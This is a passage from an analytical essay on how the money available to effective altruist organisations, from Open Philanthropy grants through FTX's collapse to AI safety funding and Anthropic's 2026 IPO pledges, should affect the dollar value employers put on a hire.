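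The rise could be steeper still, because the researcher's salary could have funded other reports. Suppose the researcher would produce 6.4 reports and cost $300,000 to employ. At eight reports per million dollars, that $300,000 would have paid for 2.4 reports, leaving the net gain of four used in the example. At two reports per million, it would have paid for only 0.6, so the net gain would be 5.8 reports and the price would be $2.9 million.

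Some people also become more valuable when there is more money, because their job is to spend it. A grantmaker who allocates $20 million a year and picks grants 5% better than anyone else would adds as much good as another $1 million of grants. If the fund doubles, the same skill is worth $2 million a year, or more if the marginal dollar also loses value.

### Money that can move

In theory, the think tank should not ask for $2 million if another charity could produce five equally good reports for $1 million. The think tank could accept $800,000, give it all to that charity and replace the four lost reports. Its price should never exceed what the most cost-effective charity would need to do equally valuable work. A job seeker who could donate to either organisation should also compare taking the job with donating $800,000, even if the think tank gives a higher figure.

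80,000 Hours thought respondents should have considered passing money on to other organisations, but doubted that they had. The question asked them to compare a colleague with a payment to their own organisation. Leaders in a hurry might not think of giving surplus money away, and they may care more about their own organisation than about others. In the 2024 survey, however, when Rethink Priorities asked how large a grant each organisation could use, one person named a particularly high sum and explained that it would go to other groups.

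Some organisations limit their reserves, and 80,000 Hours saw this as a way around the problem. An organisation that reaches its limit has to turn money down or pass it on, so its leaders have a reason to think about where else the money could go.

### One large funder arrives

Open Philanthropy at first did not fund groups that promote effective altruism. Karnofsky (2015) gave the reasons in *Why the Open Philanthropy Project isn't currently funding organizations*. According to *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Open Philanthropy later made the movement one of its focus areas and chose multi-year grants for the organisations it most wanted to support. According to 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy's arrival roughly doubled the money available to charities that support the movement. In some cases it covered up to half of a charity's budget, which was generally its limit.

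The doubling should have pushed prices up between the 2016 and 2017 surveys. But the limit of one half could have pulled them down, because it made money from other donors more useful. The terms of a grant to 80,000 Hours show how. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave it $1.125 million in May, three months before the survey, and expected to make another grant at the start of 2018. The second grant would equal the smallest of three sums:

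- $1.25 million
- whatever 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017
- whatever would bring its bank balance to $3.75 million

If the amount raised from others set the limit on Open Philanthropy's grant, an extra $100,000 from another donor would bring in a further $100,000 from Open Philanthropy, so 80,000 Hours should have accepted about half as much for losing someone. If the bank balance set the limit, the same donation would reduce the next grant by $100,000 and leave 80,000 Hours no better off, although Open Philanthropy could spend the savings elsewhere. It is unclear whether any of the respondents from 80,000 Hours considered this.

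Not every surveyed organisation had spare money. In the month of the survey, Open Philanthropy (2017) noted that the Centre for Effective Altruism had a funding gap and could make valuable use of more money.

80,000 Hours expected funding to become scarcer. The large donors it had surveyed, most of them earning to give, expected their donations to grow by 28% a year, while many of the organisations had been growing their budgets by more than 50% a year. It warned that the organisations could run short of funding within five years unless they found new donors who could match Open Philanthropy's grants.

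### The $46 billion estimate

The new donors seemed to arrive. In July 2021 Benjamin Todd added up the money that people had committed to effective altruist causes, in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*:

| Source | Committed, in billions |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | $22.5 |
| Founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange | $16.5 |
| Other GiveWell donors | $3.3 |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | $2.0 |
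| Founders Pledge, Giving What We Can and medium-sized donors | $1.8 |
| Total | $46.1 |

Open Philanthropy advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Todd thought the estimate of total funding could easily be off by $10 billion. He put the 2015 figure at about $10 billion, so the money had grown by about 37% a year, faster than the number of people.

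He called the result a funding overhang, meaning that committed money had outgrown the people and projects able to use it well. He illustrated it with what he called semi-made-up numbers. In 2015, $10 billion could yield $200 million a year indefinitely at a cautious 2%. Employing 30% of the movement's 2,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $75 million a year, leaving $125 million unused. By 2021, $50 billion could yield $1 billion a year, and employing 30% of 7,500 people would cost $225 million, leaving $775 million unused, about six times as much as in 2015.

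Todd also guessed that a year of an active member's labour was worth $50,000 to $500,000. Over a remaining career of 20 years, that comes to $1 million to $10 million per person, or $7.4 billion to $74 billion for all 7,400 active members. His central figure was about $20 billion, less than half of the committed money. He noted that in an ordinary economy, people's skills are worth more than physical capital.

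Comparing the total dollar value of labour with the funds available is partly circular. When money is plentiful, each dollar does less good, so a year of work is worth more dollars. The total for labour then rises along with the funds, so the comparison tends to understate a funding overhang.

Todd gave far higher figures for people in particular jobs. He would typically have preferred one more person in a supporting role, such as a research assistant or operations specialist, to one more donor giving $400,000 to $4 million a year. To match a grantmaker, founder or research leader who fitted the job well, a donor would have to give more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million.

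These figures are more consistent with his lower average than they seem. He estimated that about 650 people worked at effective altruist organisations. If each was worth $400,000 to $4 million a year and everyone else nothing, the average across all 7,400 active members would be about $35,000 to $350,000. But the $400,000 to $4 million figures are one adviser's guesses, and they compare an extra person with money from an extra donor, so they don't show a rise from the values employers gave in 2018.

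By October, Todd thought the word "overhang" had probably been a mistake. In the 80,000 Hours talk *The growth of effective altruism*, he said it made fundraising sound easy. Funders had not lowered their standards to match their wealth. In global health, they were looking for charities about as good as the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell estimated did 15 times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. They saved the rest of their money, hoping to find something equally good later.

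Cash transfers limit how far funding can push up the price of a hire. They could absorb billions of dollars, so a dollar for global health should never be worth much less than a dollar given to GiveDirectly. If the value of a dollar fell from the malaria standard to that level, the price of a hire would be 15 times higher, but such a fall would take far more money than the movement had. *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022) reported in August that GiveWell no longer expected to have enough money for all the cost-effective opportunities it would find. Todd had said the overhang was mainly in work on the long-term future and on the movement itself, which included AI safety employers and most of the surveyed organisations.

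### FTX and a higher bar

Todd had warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* records that Forbes put the wealth of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, at $24 billion in mid-2022. FTX collapsed that November. Moskovitz's fortune had fallen too, and by one rough count the movement's committed wealth was down by about 55% from July 2021.

Within days of FTX's collapse, Karnofsky (2022) announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that Open Philanthropy would pause most new commitments to work on the long-term future. It would have to raise its bar because it would be choosing among many more applicants, including those FTX's foundation had supported. A funder's bar is how good a grant must be for the funder to make it, so it is close to a direct measure of the marginal dollar's value.

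*We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how Open Philanthropy set the new bar. Its team leads ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged the rankings and divided them into tiers. About 40% of the money had gone to grants that the new rules would still fund, and about 70% to grants they would fund at least under some conditions. Karnofsky's best single guess for the share that would still be funded was 55%. He stressed that the grants making up the other 45% had not been bad.

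This is the strongest evidence that the value of a marginal dollar changed between the surveys. The formula implies that prices should have fallen. Karnofsky did not publish how much more good a grant now had to do, so the evidence doesn't show how much they should have fallen.

Total spending is a poor guide to the funding bar. Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's grants for 2022 exceeded $650 million, by far the most in its history, and Karnofsky expected funding for the long-term future to stay flat or rise. Yet the marginal dollar had become more valuable, because good projects were multiplying while other funders' money had gone.

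Career advice shifted in the direction the formula predicts. 80,000 Hours (2023) removed founding a new project from its priority paths in May 2023, partly because of the change in funding and partly because so many projects had recently started that one more would probably add less.

### Funding around the 2024 survey

Some employers lost money again shortly before the next survey. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop supporting certain kinds of work and, by default, would not enter new areas (Tremlett 2024, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*). Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the affected work. For an organisation that lost this funding, each remaining dollar became more valuable, so the dollar value it put on a hire should have fallen.

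Respondents to the 2024 survey estimated how large a one-year grant their organisation could use from an imaginary new funder, who would stop giving once marginal spending became less than half as cost-effective. Excluding one respondent who planned to pass the money on, Rethink Priorities found that the organisations could use a further $86.25 million in total. The mean was $7.84 million, which implies 11 organisations.

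If a funder gave an organisation so much money that an extra dollar did half as much good, the dollar value of every hire there would double. The median answer implies that this would take $5 million in a single year for a typical organisation. Among the five smaller organisations that answered by email, the median was $1 million.

The $86 million is the amount these organisations thought they could use, which isn't quite the same as a shortage. The question imagined a donor with almost unlimited money, which probably encouraged high answers. The answers also don't show whether money was scarcer than in 2018, because the earlier surveys asked about funding differently.

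### AI money in 2026

Funding for AI safety has since grown very fast. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

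A sixfold increase in funding in two years should raise the dollar value AI safety employers place on their staff, especially as Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It also says its growth depends mainly on staff time, which makes a good grantmaker more valuable.

Two things should limit the increase. Coefficient Giving still turns down many good proposals, so its funding standards have not collapsed. It also encourages its strongest grantees to spend more on computing power. A laboratory that can spend another million dollars on useful experiments without hiring anyone still has a good use for the money, so the dollar value of a hire should rise less there than at a policy group that spends nearly everything on salaries. Forethought's appeal for money in 2025 shows that growth in a field's total funding doesn't reach every employer.

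Much more may be on the way from AI companies and their staff. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the stock market flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic floated in November 2026, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of giving:

- The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
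- Staff have pledged about $23 billion in shares. The company adds up to three shares for each one pledged, which would bring in roughly $53 billion more at $95 a share.
- The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. These pledges are not legally binding.

The fund and the staff programme together were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, more than three times Todd's 2021 total. But Todd was counting money for effective altruist causes, and much of this money may go elsewhere. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and payments to particular groups of people, and it rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying. If 5% of the $156 billion reached AI safety, it would still be nearly $8 billion, almost eight times Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments.

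The timing makes the effect on today's prices harder to predict. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many Anthropic staff can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. An employer that expects plenty of money next year has less reason to save, so an extra dollar now is worth less to it and it would want more money in place of a hire. But Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. An employer in a hurry to expand might therefore accept less money in place of a hire.

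A fall in share prices should lower the dollar values employers place on hires, but only slightly, unless it is large enough for funders to raise their bars as they did in 2022. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17 and stood at $87.64 on 23 November, which reduced the $156 billion to about $144 billion.

### Looking for the effect in the surveys

How far prices should move depends on how quickly extra money loses its usefulness. Leaders at the 2017 forum guessed that $1 billion would do 4.5 times as much good as $100 million. If that pattern held for any amount of money, ten times as much would make the marginal dollar 45% as useful and multiply prices by about 2.2. In general,

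new price ÷ old price = (new funding ÷ old funding)^0.35

This assumes that the number of people and projects stays the same. It also applies a guess about one donor's lottery winnings to a whole movement, so it gives only a rough idea of size.

| Period | Change in funding | Expected change in prices | What the surveys found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2017 | Roughly doubled for charities that support the movement | Up by about 27% | The question changed |
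| 2017 to 2018 | No new donor as large as Good Ventures | Flat, or slightly down | Senior median tripled, junior median rose 80% |
| 2018 to 2021 | Committed money reached $46 billion | Up | No published prices |
| 2021 to 2024 | Committed money fell by about 55% by late 2022 | Down by about a quarter | Lower prices, from different questions |
| 2024 to 2026 | AI safety commitments up about sixfold | Up by as much as 90% in AI safety | No survey |

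Only the 2017 and 2018 surveys used nearly the same question, and prices moved between them in the direction opposite to what the supply of funding would predict. Open Philanthropy was holding its giving roughly level, and Todd later thought the number of people might have been catching up with the money. The formula would require more than twenty times as much money for funding alone to triple a price.

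It is also unsafe to attribute the lower prices of 2024 to FTX's collapse. The earlier prices date from 2018, before FTX existed, so the boom and the crash both happened between the two surveys. Open Philanthropy gave more than twice as much in 2022 as in a typical year around 2018, but there were also many more projects to fund. It is unclear whether the typical employer was shorter of money in 2024 than in 2018.

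Even if funding was scarcer in 2024, that could explain only a small part of the difference. The 2018 average for losing a junior employee was about four times the 2024 average for an empty junior post. To produce a fourfold fall, funding would have had to shrink to about 2% of its former level. Employers' 2017 answers about doubling their budgets imply that funding has a stronger effect, but even then a typical budget would have had to shrink to about 12% of its old size. Funding did not fall by anything close to either amount. The changes in the questions' wording could account for much more of the difference.

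The surveys don't show a funding effect over time. It still makes sense that employers with less use for extra money would put a higher dollar value on a hire, and this may explain a good deal of the spread between employers in the same year, because one organisation can be nearly out of money while another can't spend what it has. Rethink Priorities could use the answers it already holds to check whether organisations that could use little extra money for their size named higher values than organisations that could use a lot.

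### Pricing in a funder's money

The 2024 question about a new recruit avoids part of the problem. Respondents stated the recruit's value as money for a major funder or the community as a whole, so their own bank balance should not affect the answer.

In the earlier example, a poor think tank would want $500,000 for its researcher and a rich one would want $2 million. Now suppose both answer in terms of a funder's money, and the funder's next million would pay for five equally good reports somewhere. Both should say $800,000, since they agree about the researcher. The funder can also send the money wherever it would do the most good, so respondents no longer need to consider passing it on themselves.

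But prices from different years still aren't comparable. If other funders collapse and this funder raises its funding bar until a marginal $1 million pays for eight reports, both answers fall to $500,000. Respondents also have to agree on what the funder would do with the extra money, and the 2018 version of the question showed how much they might differ.

80,000 Hours had the same difficulty with its own "donor dollars", each worth roughly $1 given to the long-term future fund. Its planning document lists diminishing returns, a margin that shifts over time, and "hugely different views" about the value of more funding.

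Dollars given to GiveDirectly would be a steadier measure, because another billion would change the value of a cash transfer much less than the value of a grant to a small research field. Surveys from 2018, 2024 and 2027 could then use the same measure. But respondents would have to compare an AI safety researcher with cash for poor households, and in 2018 they disagreed enormously about such comparisons. A future survey could ask for both prices, one in a major funder's money and one in cash transfers. If only the first changed between surveys, the reason would probably be a change in the value of the funder's money.
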